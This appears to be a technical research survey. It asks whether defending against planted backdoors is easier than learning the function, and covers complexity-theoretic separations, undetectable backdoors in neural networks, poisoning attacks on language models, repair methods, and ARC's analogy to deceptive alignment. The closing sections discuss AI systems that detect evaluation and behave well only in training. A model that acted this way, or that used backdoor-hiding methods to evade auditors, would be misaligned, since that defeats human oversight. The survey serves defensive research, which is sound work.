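The learner builds a description one bit at a time. At each step it asks whether any description that starts with the bits chosen so far, followed by a 0, fits the whole sample. It adds a 0 if so and a 1 if not. Each question is an NP problem, because one can check a full description by evaluating it on the m examples. If P = NP, a fast algorithm can answer all R(n) questions. With 10,000-bit descriptions and η = γ = 0.01, the learner needs about 694,000 examples and asks 10,000 questions.

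If P = NP, every polynomially evaluatable class is efficiently PAC learnable, and therefore efficiently defendable by Corollary 5.2 of Christiano and colleagues. Polynomial-size circuits are one such class, so an unconditional proof that they are not efficiently defendable would also prove P ≠ NP.

Giving the evaluation program a fixed advice string for each n, as in the masked class, doesn't help. Even if the learner doesn't know the string, every function in the class still has a circuit of some polynomial size, so the learner can search for any circuit of that size that fits the sample. This requires a larger m.

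PAC learners may make random choices, so the argument works even if only RP = NP. Pitt and Valiant observed this in 1988, according to *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*. RP is the class of problems for which a fast randomised algorithm always rejects no-instances and accepts yes-instances with probability at least 2/3. A separation would therefore prove RP ≠ NP, which implies P ≠ NP. Servedio describes the same problem throughout learning theory, where hardness results have to assume strong lower bounds against general algorithms because nobody can prove them.

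### Would P ≠ NP be enough?

If a learner had to output a member of the class, assuming RP ≠ NP would be enough to prove that some class is easy to defend but hard to learn. A *halfspace* outputs 1 when a weighted sum of the input bits exceeds a threshold. Pitt and Valiant showed that, unless RP = NP, no fast algorithm can learn halfspaces with weights 0 and 1 if its output must also be such a halfspace. But fast algorithms can learn the class of all halfspaces, so a learner allowed to use other weights succeeds, and so does a defender that relearns the function.

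The conjecture's definition of PAC learning allows any hypothesis that can be evaluated quickly, which makes hardness much more difficult to prove. In *On Basing Lower-Bounds for Learning on Worst-Case Assumptions* (2008), Applebaum, Barak and Xiao asked whether P ≠ NP implies that no fast algorithm can learn polynomial-size circuits. A separation requires at least that no such algorithm exists, since a fast learner for circuits would learn every polynomially evaluatable class.

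The natural proof would be a *reduction*, a fast procedure that can use any circuit learner to solve an NP-complete problem such as SAT (deciding whether a formula can be satisfied). Given a formula z, the procedure writes a generator, a program that turns random bits r into a labelled example (x, y). The procedure then passes examples from the generator to the learner and uses the learner's hypothesis to decide whether z is satisfiable.

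Applebaum and colleagues noticed that the procedure might not need the learner, because it has the generator's code. To label an input x, it could look for random bits that make the generator output x, run the generator on them and read off the label. This label is correct if the labels are a function of x. So if a fast algorithm can invert the part of the generator that produces x, the procedure can make its own hypothesis and solve SAT without the learner. If SAT is hard, that part of the generator must therefore be hard to invert, which makes it a kind of one-way function.

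It produces an *auxiliary-input one-way function*, which takes an extra public input, here the formula z. Every fast inverter fails for infinitely many z, but different inverters may fail for different z, and there may be no known way to find a z for which a given inverter fails. This guarantee is too weak for most cryptography. But if some NP problem is hard on average, drawing its instances at random gives an ordinary one-way function.

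Nobody knows whether average-case hardness in NP implies one-way functions. Russell Impagliazzo called the possible world in which NP is hard on average but one-way functions don't exist Pessiland. A reduction from SAT to learning circuits would rule Pessiland out, so finding one would be a breakthrough in cryptography.

The result covers three kinds of reduction:

- Karp reductions, which turn the formula into a single set of examples and ask only whether a small circuit explains the labels;
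- non-adaptive reductions, which choose all their learning tasks in advance;
- reductions that work in a constant number of rounds, where each round's tasks may depend on hypotheses from earlier rounds.

This argument doesn't cover fully adaptive reductions, which may use any polynomial number of rounds. Replacing the learner with an inverter multiplies the running time by a polynomial factor in each round, so the total stays polynomial only if the number of rounds is constant.

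### A reduction that cryptography would supply

Applebaum and colleagues claim that some of these reductions would even collapse the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of ever larger complexity classes starting with NP, to its second level. Most complexity theorists consider such a collapse implausible, which suggests that no such reduction exists. But Goldberg and Kabanets (2025), in *Witness Encryption and NP-hardness of Learning*, give a reason to think one does.

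*Witness encryption* encrypts a message under a formula z instead of a key. Anyone who knows a satisfying assignment for z can decrypt the message. If z has no satisfying assignment, no fast algorithm can learn anything about the message. This gives a simple reduction. The generator encrypts a random bit under z and outputs the ciphertext as the input and the bit as its label. If z is satisfiable, a small circuit containing a satisfying assignment labels every ciphertext correctly. If z isn't satisfiable, no fast hypothesis does better than guessing. An algorithm that learns small circuits would therefore solve SAT.

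Goldberg and Kabanets prove that witness encryption for NP exists if and only if a reduction of roughly this form exists. Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) implies witness encryption, so anyone who believes that iO exists should also believe that such a reduction exists.

That is hard to reconcile with the claimed collapse, since together they would imply that iO collapses the polynomial hierarchy. The two are consistent if the collapse applies only to reductions that still work when the hypothesis is too slow to compute. The reduction from witness encryption may not work in that case, because a hypothesis with unlimited time might decrypt messages encrypted under unsatisfiable formulas too. Applebaum and colleagues prove the collapse more directly for reductions in which no function at all can predict the labels when the formula is unsatisfiable.

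The 2008 result on one-way functions also has gaps. Goldberg and Kabanets point out that it assumes one reduction works for every polynomial limit on the size of the learner's hypothesis. It therefore doesn't cover using a different reduction for each limit, which would still show that learning circuits is hard if NP is. The result also assumes that the examples aren't much shorter than the formula.

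These results don't show that P ≠ NP alone implies a separation, because the reduction needs witness encryption. Goldberg and Kabanets show that an unconditional reduction of this form would yield a type of public-key encryption from the assumption that randomised algorithms can't solve NP problems quickly. That would be an even larger step in cryptography than ruling out Pessiland.

In June 2026, Goldberg, Juvekar and Kabanets extended the reduction to distributions that give every n-bit input a positive probability, in *Non-Levin NP-Hardness of Implicit MCSP and PAC Learning under Few Assumptions*. They assume subexponentially secure iO and a conjecture from logic, which is roughly that for every proof system, some other system has far shorter proofs of some statements. Their theorem shows that a reduction exists, but they don't know how to write it down. They describe an unconditional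 proof that learning circuits is NP-hard as currently out of reach.

### NP-hardness and the number of examples

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* gets around the 2008 obstacle by limiting how many examples the learner sees. Its class has one function f_φ for each formula φ. Each input is a formula and a position i. If the formula is φ and φ is satisfiable, f_φ outputs the i-th bit of an error-correcting encoding of φ's first satisfying assignment. Otherwise it outputs 0, so f_φ is 0 everywhere when φ is unsatisfiable.

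A fast learner can memorise the inputs with label 1. Each function has on the order of n such inputs, so on the order of n/η examples are enough. A learner with unlimited time needs about 1/η examples, however large n is, because one example with label 1 contains the formula φ, and the learner can then find the satisfying assignment by brute force.

Suppose a polynomial-time learner needed only m examples. To solve SAT for φ, one could pick m random positions, try all 2^m ways to label them, and run the learner on each labelling. If φ is satisfiable, one of the labellings is correct, and the learner's hypothesis from that labelling is likely to be close enough to the encoded assignment for the code to correct the errors. One can then check whether the decoded assignment satisfies φ. If m is at most a constant times log n, then 2^m is polynomial in n and the whole procedure runs in polynomial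 time. So unless RP = NP, no polynomial-time learner can succeed with so few examples.

This reduction is non-adaptive, but it works only because one of the guessed labellings must be right. Most of them match no function in the class. If the learner needs n examples, the procedure must try 2^n labellings, so the argument can't show that the class is hard to learn from any polynomial number of examples.

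The paper also uses the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis to derive a sharper gap, in which a learner with fewer than cn examples, for some small constant c, would need exponential time. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* contradicts that hypothesis, so the sharper gap is no longer supported. The result that assumes RP ≠ NP is unaffected.

Because the class is efficiently PAC learnable from enough examples, it is also efficiently defendable, so it can't prove Conjecture 5.4. The shortage of examples doesn't affect the defender, though. Two different functions in the class are never both 1 on the same input, because their formulas differ. This is the property that made the commitment class with separate blocks easy to defend, so the same check, with ⌈1/δ⌉ examples, works here. (No referee has checked this application.)

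The defender needs 100 examples for 99% confidence, whatever the value of n. Unless RP = NP, a fast learner needs a number of examples that grows faster than log n. So the standard worst-case assumption that RP ≠ NP is enough to separate defence from learning in the number of examples needed.

### Hard learning without one-way functions

The conjecture assumes one-way functions, but a separation may not need them. A 2009 construction supports this, although its purpose was to compare learning with zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

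A proof *relativizes* if it remains valid when every algorithm it mentions can query the same oracle, whatever the oracle is. The proof of Corollary 5.2 relativizes because it involves only running the learner and counting votes. Finding one oracle that makes a statement false is enough to show that the statement has no relativizing proof.

*On basing ZK ≠ BPP on the hardness of PAC learning* (Xiao, 2009) constructs an oracle relative to which no fast algorithm can learn circuits, yet auxiliary-input one-way functions don't exist. Ordinary one-way functions are a special case, so they don't exist either. The construction assigns a function R_z to each n-bit string z. With probability 2^(−n/2), z is *hard* and R_z is a random function. Otherwise R_z is 0 everywhere. For n = 100, about 10^15 of the 10^30 strings are hard.

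The oracle answers queries about R_z for any string z that the user names. It also carries out long computations with these functions, but it does not search for hard strings. A learner who sees examples from R_z for a hard z can't find z, so the labels look random. An inverter, by contrast, knows the code of the function it has to invert, so it can work out which strings that code often queries on random inputs. There are only polynomially many of these, and the other hard strings rarely affect the output.

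The functions R_z are also easy to defend, by the following argument, which no referee has checked. The functions are independent and random, apart from the all-zero function, which can appear at most once in a star. A given choice of functions and inputs therefore forms a star of size t with probability at most 2^(−t(t−1)). There are at most 2^(n(2t+1)) choices. With t = 2n + 3, the expected number of stars is at most 2^(−3n−6), so the star number is almost certainly at most 2n + 2. A defender who always accepts then fails with probability at most (n + 1)ε, whatever D is.

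Relative to Xiao's oracle, this class is therefore efficiently defendable but not efficiently PAC learnable, even though there are no one-way functions. If the argument is correct, no relativizing proof can show that a separation requires one-way functions.

Many other learning tasks do become easy without one-way functions. Hirahara and Nanashima (2023), in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*, consider examples from an unknown fast generator with an s-bit secret chosen by another fast process. If even a slightly weaker form of one-way function doesn't exist, a fast algorithm can learn from such examples on average. It needs on the order of s/η² examples and works even when no function fits the labels perfectly.

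This result doesn't cover a worst-case f and D, which PAC learning and the backdoor game both allow. The running time of Hirahara and Nanashima's learner grows exponentially with the secret's *computational depth*, which is roughly how many more bits it takes to describe the secret with a fast program than with a program that has no time limit. Fast processes almost never produce strings of large depth, but an attacker with unlimited time could choose one.

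Xiao's hard strings show how this can happen. A program with unlimited time could list all the hard strings and identify any one of them by its place in the list, which takes about n/2 bits. A fast program cannot make the list, so it must contain nearly all n bits of the string. The depth is therefore about n/2, and the learner would take exponential time.

The input distribution alone can also make a class hard to learn. *Samplability makes learning easier* (2025) shows that, relative to a random oracle, there is a class that a fast algorithm can learn whenever a fast generator produces the inputs, but that takes exponential time to learn under some other distribution.

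More recent work hasn't ruled out Pessiland. *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland*, by Hirahara and Nanashima, relates both average-case hardness in NP and the existence of one-way functions to the problem of approximating the length of the shortest program that predicts given data well. Whether average-case hardness in NP implies one-way functions is still open. *Quantum Pessiland* (2026) studies whether NP could be hard on average in a world where even quantum cryptography is impossible.

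### Relativizing proofs fail in both directions

The converse to Corollary 5.2 is the claim that every efficiently defendable class is efficiently learnable. The random oracle class of Christiano and colleagues rules out any relativizing proof of this claim, even if the claim is limited to polynomially evaluatable classes. A proof would have to use some property of real computation that fails when programs can query a random function.

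Relativizing proofs can't establish an unconditional separation either. Baker, Gill and Solovay showed in 1975 that P = NP relative to some oracles. With such an oracle, the learner that builds its description bit by bit runs in polynomial time, so every polynomially evaluatable class is both learnable and defendable.

Proofs that start from a cryptographic assumption don't face this obstacle, because the assumption is false whenever P = NP. If its proof is correct, the separation based on one-way permutations relativizes. It also means that a proof that every class that is easy to defend is easy to learn would show that one-way permutations don't exist, which few cryptographers expect.

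Some important proofs don't relativize. Xiao gives the example of Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson's theorem that, if one-way functions exist, every NP problem has a zero-knowledge proof. They gave a protocol for one NP-complete problem, colouring a graph with three colours, and translated all other NP problems into it. The translation fails for computations that query an arbitrary oracle, because a graph can't encode the oracle's answers. An unconditional separation would need a method that similarly uses the details of computation and is strong enough to prove P ≠ NP.

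Applebaum and colleagues note that hardness results need no assumptions against a weaker kind of learner, the *statistical query* learner. It cannot see individual examples and can only request estimates of averages, such as how often the label equals the third input bit. The standard example is the class of parities, where each function adds up a hidden subset of the input bits modulo 2. Under the uniform distribution, a statistical query learner needs exponentially many queries to find the right parity.

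Parities are easy to defend. Their star number is at most n, for the same reason as in Chen's class, so a defender who always accepts fails with probability at most nε/2. But an ordinary PAC learner sees individual examples, so it can find the hidden subset by solving linear equations.

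## Does the answer change if the attacker is bounded or the defender has another task?

A class can still be easy to defend but hard to learn if the attacker is limited to polynomial time, because this limit makes more classes defendable without making any more learnable. Changing the defender's task matters more. Some tasks are impossible even for classes that are trivial to learn, and others are always at least as hard as learning.

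### A backdoor attacker with limited time

Suppose both players in the backdoor game must run in polynomial time. The defender still gets a full description of a function and one input, and still has to tell clean pairs from backdoored ones. The attacker now has to compute f, and later f*, quickly, and must supply D as a fast program that generates inputs. Otherwise the attacker could use D to get around its time limit, for example by choosing a D that always produces an input containing the solution to a hard problem.

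Every defence against unlimited attackers also works against polynomial-time ones, so learnable classes remain defendable. Circuits remain undefendable because the obfuscation attack runs in polynomial time. Limiting the attacker's running time can help the defender only when valid backdoors exist but are hard to find.

Even against a bounded attacker, not every pseudorandom function gives a separation. Two keys with nearly the same function do no harm if the attacker cannot find them, but pseudorandomness only restricts observers who lack the key, and here the attacker picks the keys. In the family whose keys (K, z) flip one value of PRF_K, the attacker gets a near-duplicate by changing z. Ruling this out takes something more like *collision resistance*. A hash function shortens long strings, so many pairs of strings have the same hash. It is collision-resistant if no fast algorithm can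 find such a pair.

If collision-resistant hash functions exist, some class is easy to defend against fast attackers but not against unlimited ones, though no referee has checked this example. It uses a different kind of commitment scheme from the earlier constructions. Almost every commitment could contain any string, so even unlimited computation reveals almost nothing about the contents, but no fast algorithm can open one commitment as two different strings. Cryptographers build such schemes from collision-resistant hash functions, using a public hash key drawn at random once, before the game.

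Each description in the class consists of a polynomial-size circuit C and a random string r, with c = Com(C; r). An input has two parts, y and u, and

f(y, u) = C(u) if y = c, and 0 otherwise.

A fast attacker can't find two different circuits with the same commitment, so f and f* are never both 1 on the same input. The earlier check for functions with separate blocks therefore works with the same guarantee, apart from the negligible chance that the attacker breaks the commitment.

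A computationally unbounded attacker can let C be an obfuscated pseudorandom function and make D uniform over its block. After seeing the trigger, it builds the obfuscated backdoored circuit C* from the proof of Theorem 5.5 and searches for a string r* such that Com(C*; r*) = c. Because c reveals almost nothing about the circuit it commits to, r* looks like any other random string. A fast defender can then only guess, as with plain circuits.

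This class is also hard to learn, since C can be a pseudorandom function. But the separation between defending and learning doesn't require a bounded attacker. If a public string R is drawn at random before the game, one-way functions are enough, because almost every choice of R in Naor's commitment scheme works against attackers with any amount of computing power.

PAC learning still allows a worst-case function and distribution. If a fast process had to choose both in PAC learning too, a separation would probably need something close to one-way functions. Without such functions, Hirahara and Nanashima's average-case learner would usually succeed, and no fast process could find Xiao's hard strings.

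### Attacks that alter the input

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier misclassify it. The attacker chooses the altered input and doesn't change the classifier, whereas a backdoor attacker changes the classifier but must use a random trigger.

In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) asked whether a classifier can be safe only because its attackers have limited computing time. In their game, a learner trains a classifier on random examples, and then a new input x with correct label y is drawn at random. The attacker sees both x and y, can query the classifier, and may change up to b bits of x. The classifier then either labels the resulting input or reports tampering, and the attacker wins if the label is wrong.

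Their construction starts from any task with a vulnerable classifier and adds a digital signature to every input. Only the holder of a private key can produce a signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. Each input carries its own public key and a signature of its contents. The new classifier checks the signature, reports tampering if it is invalid, and otherwise applies the old classifier.

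The input stores the public key in an error-correcting code, so replacing it with the attacker's own key takes more changes than the attacker is allowed. A fast attacker then succeeds about as often as the old classifier errs on untouched inputs. An attacker with unlimited computation can forge a signature, so it needs only as many changes as it needed against the old classifier, plus the length of a signature. That length can be as small as a power of log n if sufficiently hard one-way functions exist.

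Garg and colleagues also construct a task for classifiers that must always output a label. Fast attackers almost never succeed against these classifiers, while attackers with unlimited time succeed in about half of cases. Both tasks are artificial, and it is unclear whether anything similar holds for images. Earlier work had shown that limited time doesn't always stop attackers, because a fast algorithm can find adversarial examples when the parts of an input are independent and the attacker may change a small share of them.

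Any such gap between fast and unlimited attackers also requires computational hardness. Garg and colleagues prove that if a fast program can sample the inputs, the gap can be used to generate satisfiable formulas that no fast algorithm can solve.

*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck and colleagues, 2018) limits the learner instead, constructing tasks for which robust classifiers exist but fast learners can't find them. According to Garg and colleagues, if one-way functions exist, there are tasks where an unlimited attacker almost always fools every classifier a fast learner produces. With signatures added to such a task, unlimited attackers still fool every fast learner's classifier, but some classifier resists all fast attackers.

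Defending can't be easier than learning in this setting, because training a robust classifier requires learning the task. The attacker may leave the input unchanged, so a robust classifier must also be accurate on ordinary inputs.

### How much more time does the attacker need?

Polynomial time is a coarse limit, and a real attacker may have more computing power than the defender. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2026) measure the attacker and defender by circuit size. A *transferable attack* produces a batch of inputs without seeing any model. Every defender below a certain size answers many of these inputs wrongly and can't tell the batch from a natural one. An *adversarial defence* publishes an accurate model and a rule for flagging suspicious inputs. Every attacker below a certain size either fails to cause many errors or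 noticeably changes how often the rule flags inputs.

Gluch and colleagues prove that if circuits of size about √S can learn a classification task, then the task has either a single attack that beats every defender much smaller than √S or a single defence that holds against every attacker much smaller than √S. This attack or defence has size of order S, which is well over the square of its opponents' size.

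The guarantees are modest. For one choice of parameters, the attack causes errors on 21% of its inputs and changes the flag rate by at most 2 percentage points. The matching defence may be wrong on up to 54% of an attacker's inputs, or may detect the attacker only through a change of 0.1 percentage points in the flag rate. Another choice lowers the 54% to 25%, but the attack then causes errors on only 10% of its inputs, and the defence may have to rely on a change of 0.005 percentage points. The defence may also need size S, while learning needs only about √S.

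For generative tasks, where one question can have many valid answers, the result fails when the gap is slightly less than quadratic. Under strong cryptographic assumptions, Gluch and colleagues construct a task with neither a transferable attack nor an adversarial defence of this kind. But the task does have a defence that continues computing after the attacker's inputs arrive. Training it takes size of order S, answering takes about √S more, up to a factor polynomial in n, and it withstands attackers of size of order S. Any fixed model that takes the same effort to train fails against some much smaller attackers. The defence benefits from seeing the input before it finishes computing, as the defender does in the backdoor game.

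### Inspecting a model before use

An auditor who inspects a model before deployment has no input to judge. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studied this case with both the attacker and the auditor required to be fast. The attacker trains a model and keeps a secret key that lets it flip the model's label on any input by changing the input slightly. The auditor wins by distinguishing such models from honestly trained ones.

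Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove two kinds of guarantee for the attacker. The *black-box* guarantee is that no fast auditor who can only query the backdoored model can find even one input on which it differs from the original. This holds for every classifier, assuming secure digital signatures exist. It doesn't cover auditors who can read the model, because the program may contain a visible signature check. A runtime defender could then run that check on each input.

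The *white-box* guarantee holds even when the auditor has the complete model and the training data. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove it for two narrow kinds of model: one that learns from random Fourier features (randomly chosen waves applied to the input) and a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. The attacker uses the prescribed data and training procedure, and tampers only with the random numbers. The guarantee relies on the hardness of lattice problems for the first model, and for the second on the hardness of finding a planted clique (a group of fully connected points hidden in a random graph).

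Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended white-box undetectability to deep networks and to auditors with unlimited time. Their result has three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the n input values by a fixed matrix of normally distributed random numbers, which reduces them to a much smaller number m.
- The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much.
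- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

The attacker's secret is a list z of n numbers, each 1 or −1. For every input x, the model gives almost the same output on x and x + z, although the two inputs differ in every position. This is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example, where a small change in the input causes a large change in the output. An attacker could use this to disguise one input as a match for another. If learning with errors (LWE) is hard, no fast algorithm that lacks z can find any two inputs with outputs nearly as close. The attacker's advantage over everyone else grows roughly like 2^(n/m).

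An auditor can't find the backdoor because honest models have such lists too. Nearly every random matrix of this shape has them, but they are hard to find, and the attacker differs from everyone else only in knowing one. (The attacker can't use the backdoor freely, since anyone who sees both x and x + z can subtract one from the other to get z.)

The two kinds of model can still differ slightly when a backdoor is "undetectable". Bogdanov and colleagues show that the best possible test has an advantage of about √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor, and that a fast test comes close. If n is 10,000 times m, the advantage is about 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, so an auditor judging one model is right about 50.5% of the time.

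Their result also fixes a weakness of the 2022 lattice-based backdoor. Bogdanov and colleagues report that a fast algorithm without the key can produce stronger adversarial examples for that model than the key provides. The key therefore gave its owner no real advantage, even though nobody could detect that it existed.

A class can be easy to learn without being easy to inspect. For example, indicator functions are easy to learn, but no defender can protect them without seeing the input.

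### Repair without detection

A user who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to make it safe. The simplest method, *randomised smoothing*, adds random noise to the input many times and takes the model's most common answer. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show that this can neutralise a backdoor if the user knows a bound on how much the attacker changes inputs. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use larger changes. Alam and Saalmann point out in *Backdoors in ML* (2026), a set of MIT lecture notes, that the attacker can also corrupt the model on the whole region around a chosen input, so that all the noisy copies give the attacker's answer.

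A better method computes the answer from the model's outputs on other, randomly chosen inputs. Alam and Saalmann give the example of a calculator that gives wrong sums for a few unknown pairs of numbers. To add x and y safely, the user picks a random number r, has the calculator find x + r and y − r, and has it add the results. The user repeats this with new values of r and takes the most common answer. If the arithmetic is modulo some N, x + r and y − r are individually uniformly random. The calculator never has to add x and y, so an attacker who corrupts only that sum gains almost nothing.

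Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) developed this idea into a theory of repair in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. The attacker, which may have unlimited time, supplies any model that is accurate on average and chooses the input x*. The defender must be fast and can only query the model, but may also draw correctly labelled examples. It succeeds if its answers are accurate and essentially the same whichever model the attacker supplied.

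In the backdoor game, the attacker chooses D and the original function, but the trigger is random. The attacker's powers here are almost the reverse. The attacker does not control the true labels or the distribution, and the defender can rely on their structure.

Suppose the true labels are close to a linear function of n real numbers, and the inputs are uniform over a bounded convex region. The defender picks a random line through x* and two points on it, chosen so that each point on its own is uniform over the region. It queries the model at both points, fits a straight line through the two values, and reads off the value at x*. It repeats this and takes the median of the results, which protects against a few bad values.

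Learning a linear function from scratch takes on the order of n correctly labelled examples. Repair takes no labelled examples, and the number of queries doesn't depend on n. With n = 10,000 and 100 repetitions, the defender makes 200 queries to repair each input, while learning the function takes about 10,000 examples. After about 50 inputs, the defender has made more queries than relearning would take examples, but querying a model is usually far cheaper than collecting correct labels.

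This method loses accuracy in high dimensions. Most of a region's volume lies near its boundary, so the two points tend to be close together and far from x*. Extending the line to x* then magnifies errors by a factor of order n. For n = 10,000, the guarantee gives answers within 0.1 of the truth only if the original model is within 0.0000005 on almost all inputs. If the noise in the true labels is not malicious, an improved version reduces the factor to about n^0.9, but it needs some correctly labelled examples.

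For polynomials of degree d, the defender queries d + 1 points on each line and fits a polynomial in one variable. A polynomial of degree 3 in 100 variables has up to 176,851 coefficients, so relearning it takes about that many examples. Repair with 100 repetitions takes 400 queries and no examples. But errors can grow by a factor of order (nd²)^d, which is about 700 million here, and few real models are accurate enough for repair to work despite that. Errors don't grow this way in exact arithmetic over a finite field with enough elements. Alam and Saalmann explain that each line then gives exactly the right answer with probability at least 2/3, if the model is wrong on at most a fraction 1/(3(d + 1)) of inputs.

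Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also repair whole models. Their example is the class of 0/1-valued functions of degree log₂ n, which includes the (log₂ n)-juntas and decision trees of depth log₂ n. With uniform inputs, the defender uses membership queries to find the parities that correlate with the model, as in the slower defence for decision trees. It then replaces the model's correlation values with new measurements from correctly labelled examples. The model affects only which parities the defender finds, and any sufficiently accurate model leads to the same list.

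Repair takes polynomial time, whereas learning the class from uniform random examples includes the open problem of learning juntas. If juntas are as hard to learn as many researchers believe, repair is faster than learning by more than any polynomial factor. However, the theorem requires the supplied model to be extremely accurate. For n = 1,000, it can be wrong on at most about one in 36 million inputs. Repair also needs on the order of n⁴ correctly labelled examples.

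These savings depend on knowing the distribution, for example that it is uniform. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues cite a 2009 theorem of Feldman showing that membership queries don't make learning easier when the distribution is arbitrary and the labels need not fit any function in the class. A learner can draw a large sample and treat it as the whole set of inputs, so it can answer its own queries. Finite automata are easy to learn with queries only because some automaton is guaranteed to fit the labels. Repairing an honest model by queries amounts to learning with queries, so in this general setting it can't be much easier than learning from examples.

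The theorem doesn't apply to a defender who reads the model's description. It also doesn't apply to the backdoor game, where the defender only has to detect a changed value and doesn't need to know the true labels.

### Backdoors that arrive through training data

A poisoning attacker doesn't write the model's weights. It adds examples to the training data and leaves the training procedure to install the backdoor. The defender's task in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* is to reconstruct the rule V that decides which inputs are triggers. Both sides run in polynomial time. The main result, that the defender can relearn whatever the attacker taught, has four assumptions:

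- The rule V affects training only through labels. The attacker supplies examples (x, V(x)) with inputs drawn independently from some D, and the network's architecture and random numbers don't depend on V.
- The backdoor has to work on inputs from the same D.
- The defender knows the training procedure and can see the weights and everything the model receives as input.
- The defender has at least as many labelled examples (x, V(x)) from D as the attacker used.

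The attacker may choose D with V in mind, for instance by including many triggers. The defender runs the same training procedure on its own examples to get a model with the same kind of backdoor, then classifies a new input by checking whether this backdoor fires. If the procedure normally produces backdoors that miss 2% of triggers and fire on 1% of other inputs, the defender's copy of V is wrong on at most 2% of inputs from D.

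So an attacker cannot install a rule this way if the rule is too hard to learn. The paper reports a test of this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules of the same form that each depended on a secret key. When the key was a single secret position in the input, the attacker's and defender's success rose together as they got more data. When it was a random key that made the rule as hard to learn as a standard lattice problem is to solve, neither did better than chance.

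The fourth assumption is the hardest to meet in practice. A defender who has the weights still doesn't have a representative set of triggers, and would have to collect them by testing the model or investigating past attacks. The theorem also doesn't cover detecting or removing the backdoor.

The first assumption excludes the white-box attacks on random Fourier features and deep networks, in which the attacker tampers with the random numbers. It also excludes the obfuscation attack on circuits, in which the attacker writes the function directly.

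### Where defence is cheaper than learning

Repairing near-linear and near-polynomial functions provably takes fewer correctly labelled examples than learning them, and the proof needs no unproven assumption. Functions of logarithmic degree can be repaired in polynomial time, but repairing them takes fewer correctly labelled examples than learning them only if no fast algorithm can learn the class.

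In the backdoor game, the depth check for decision trees under uniform inputs is faster than any learner, whether or not the attacker is bounded. The commitment classes would give a gap between defending and learning that is larger than any polynomial under cryptographic assumptions, if their proofs are correct.

For the defender's other tasks, defending is not known to be easier than learning. Training a robust classifier includes learning the classification task, and reconstructing a poisoned rule takes the defender as many examples as the attacker used. Inspecting a model in advance can fail no matter how much time the auditor has, even when the class is trivial to learn.

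## What does this say about hidden behaviour in trained AI systems?

Christiano and colleagues studied the backdoor game as an analogy for *deceptive alignment*, a term Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019. A deceptively aligned AI system behaves well in training because it has worked out that it is in training, and behaves badly once it sees signs that it no longer is. The worry is that ordinary training could produce this behaviour without anyone intending it, so ARC treats the training process as the attacker.

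| In the game | In a trained AI system |
|---|---|
| Distribution D | The inputs the system sees in training |
| Original function f | A fully cooperative system |
| Backdoored function f* | A deceptively aligned system |
| Trigger x* | An input on which the deceptive system stops cooperating |

Judging one input at a time suits the worry about hidden behaviour, because developers can monitor a system while people use it. The backdoor analogy is pessimistic about f, the cooperative system, because no adversary chooses that system in practice. ARC lets the attacker choose f because so little is known about what a cooperative system would look like.

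In *Returning to ARC*, the post announcing his return as executive director, Christiano (2026) writes that AI systems already detect when they are being evaluated. A system whose only goal was to be deployed as widely as possible would therefore look aligned in every evaluation, and training would reinforce that behaviour.

### How rarely the two systems can disagree

By Theorem 4.1, a defender with unlimited time wins with high confidence if ε is small compared with 1/d, where d is the VC dimension. ARC assumes that the number of training examples grows in proportion to the number of parameters, and so roughly to d, and argues that training then keeps ε this small. If ε were large compared with 1/d, f and f* would disagree on many training examples, and training would remove the bad behaviour. A deceptive system that survives training should therefore have an ε small enough for detection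 to be statistically possible.

The constants are less reassuring. Suppose training uses c examples per parameter, and bad behaviour survives only if it would appear less than once on average during training, so that ε is below 1/(cd). The voting defence then guarantees a confidence of 1 − 15/c, which exceeds 50% only if c is above 30. Reaching 99% takes 1,500 examples per parameter. The vote may do much better than its guarantee, but ARC's argument only shows that ε is at most of order 1/d, and the theorem requires it to be far smaller.

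### Triggers that nobody draws at random

A more serious problem is that the vote relies on a random trigger. A deceptively aligned system would instead choose when to misbehave by reasoning about its situation, and it might wait for a kind of input that training never produces. A relearned model could be right on 99.99% of training inputs and still be wrong on every input of that kind.

ARC also points out that training new models from scratch could reproduce the fault. If the new models all stop cooperating on the same cue, their outputs match the suspect system's, so the defender accepts the input.

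The Boltzmann strategy avoids retraining by resampling near the given function, f. Christiano and colleagues also show that when f comes from a fixed distribution instead of an adversary, the resampled functions only have to be close to f on average over that distribution. But resampling still replaces a strange function with a more normal one, and a deceptive system may not count as strange. ARC worries that many such methods favour deception, because reasoning about consequences is a deep and general strategy.

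This is why it matters whether defence can differ from learning. If relearning the function were the only way to defend it, the positive results on defence would have little bearing on deceptive alignment. But not every separation between defence and learning helps. Always accepting is enough to defend the random oracle class because the attacker has almost no valid backdoors to choose from, whereas a deceptively aligned system is, by assumption, a valid backdoor that training has already found.

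### Looking for the mechanism

A deceptively aligned system needs some mechanism to detect whether it is still in training. Christiano and colleagues hope that a mechanistic defence, like the depth check for decision trees, could find this mechanism, because the mechanism would be active on the trigger and inactive on most random inputs. Such a defence wouldn't need a second model from the same training process, so it wouldn't inherit that model's faults.

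The proof for trees doesn't carry over directly, because it also requires a random trigger. An attacker who could choose the trigger would pick an input that reaches a rare leaf in f, then build an f* in which the same input reaches a common leaf, so the depth check would not flag it. The equivalent in deceptive alignment would be a cooperative system that handles the input in a special way and a deceptive one that handles it normally.

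ARC expects the reverse, because the deceptive system is the one that reasons about whether it is in training. The random trigger stands in for that difference, which ARC found hard to formalise. So the case for applying the results to trained AI systems rests on an intuition about how deceptive systems work that the theorems don't test. Read's formula is another reason for caution, because its rare trigger looks ordinary at every gate.

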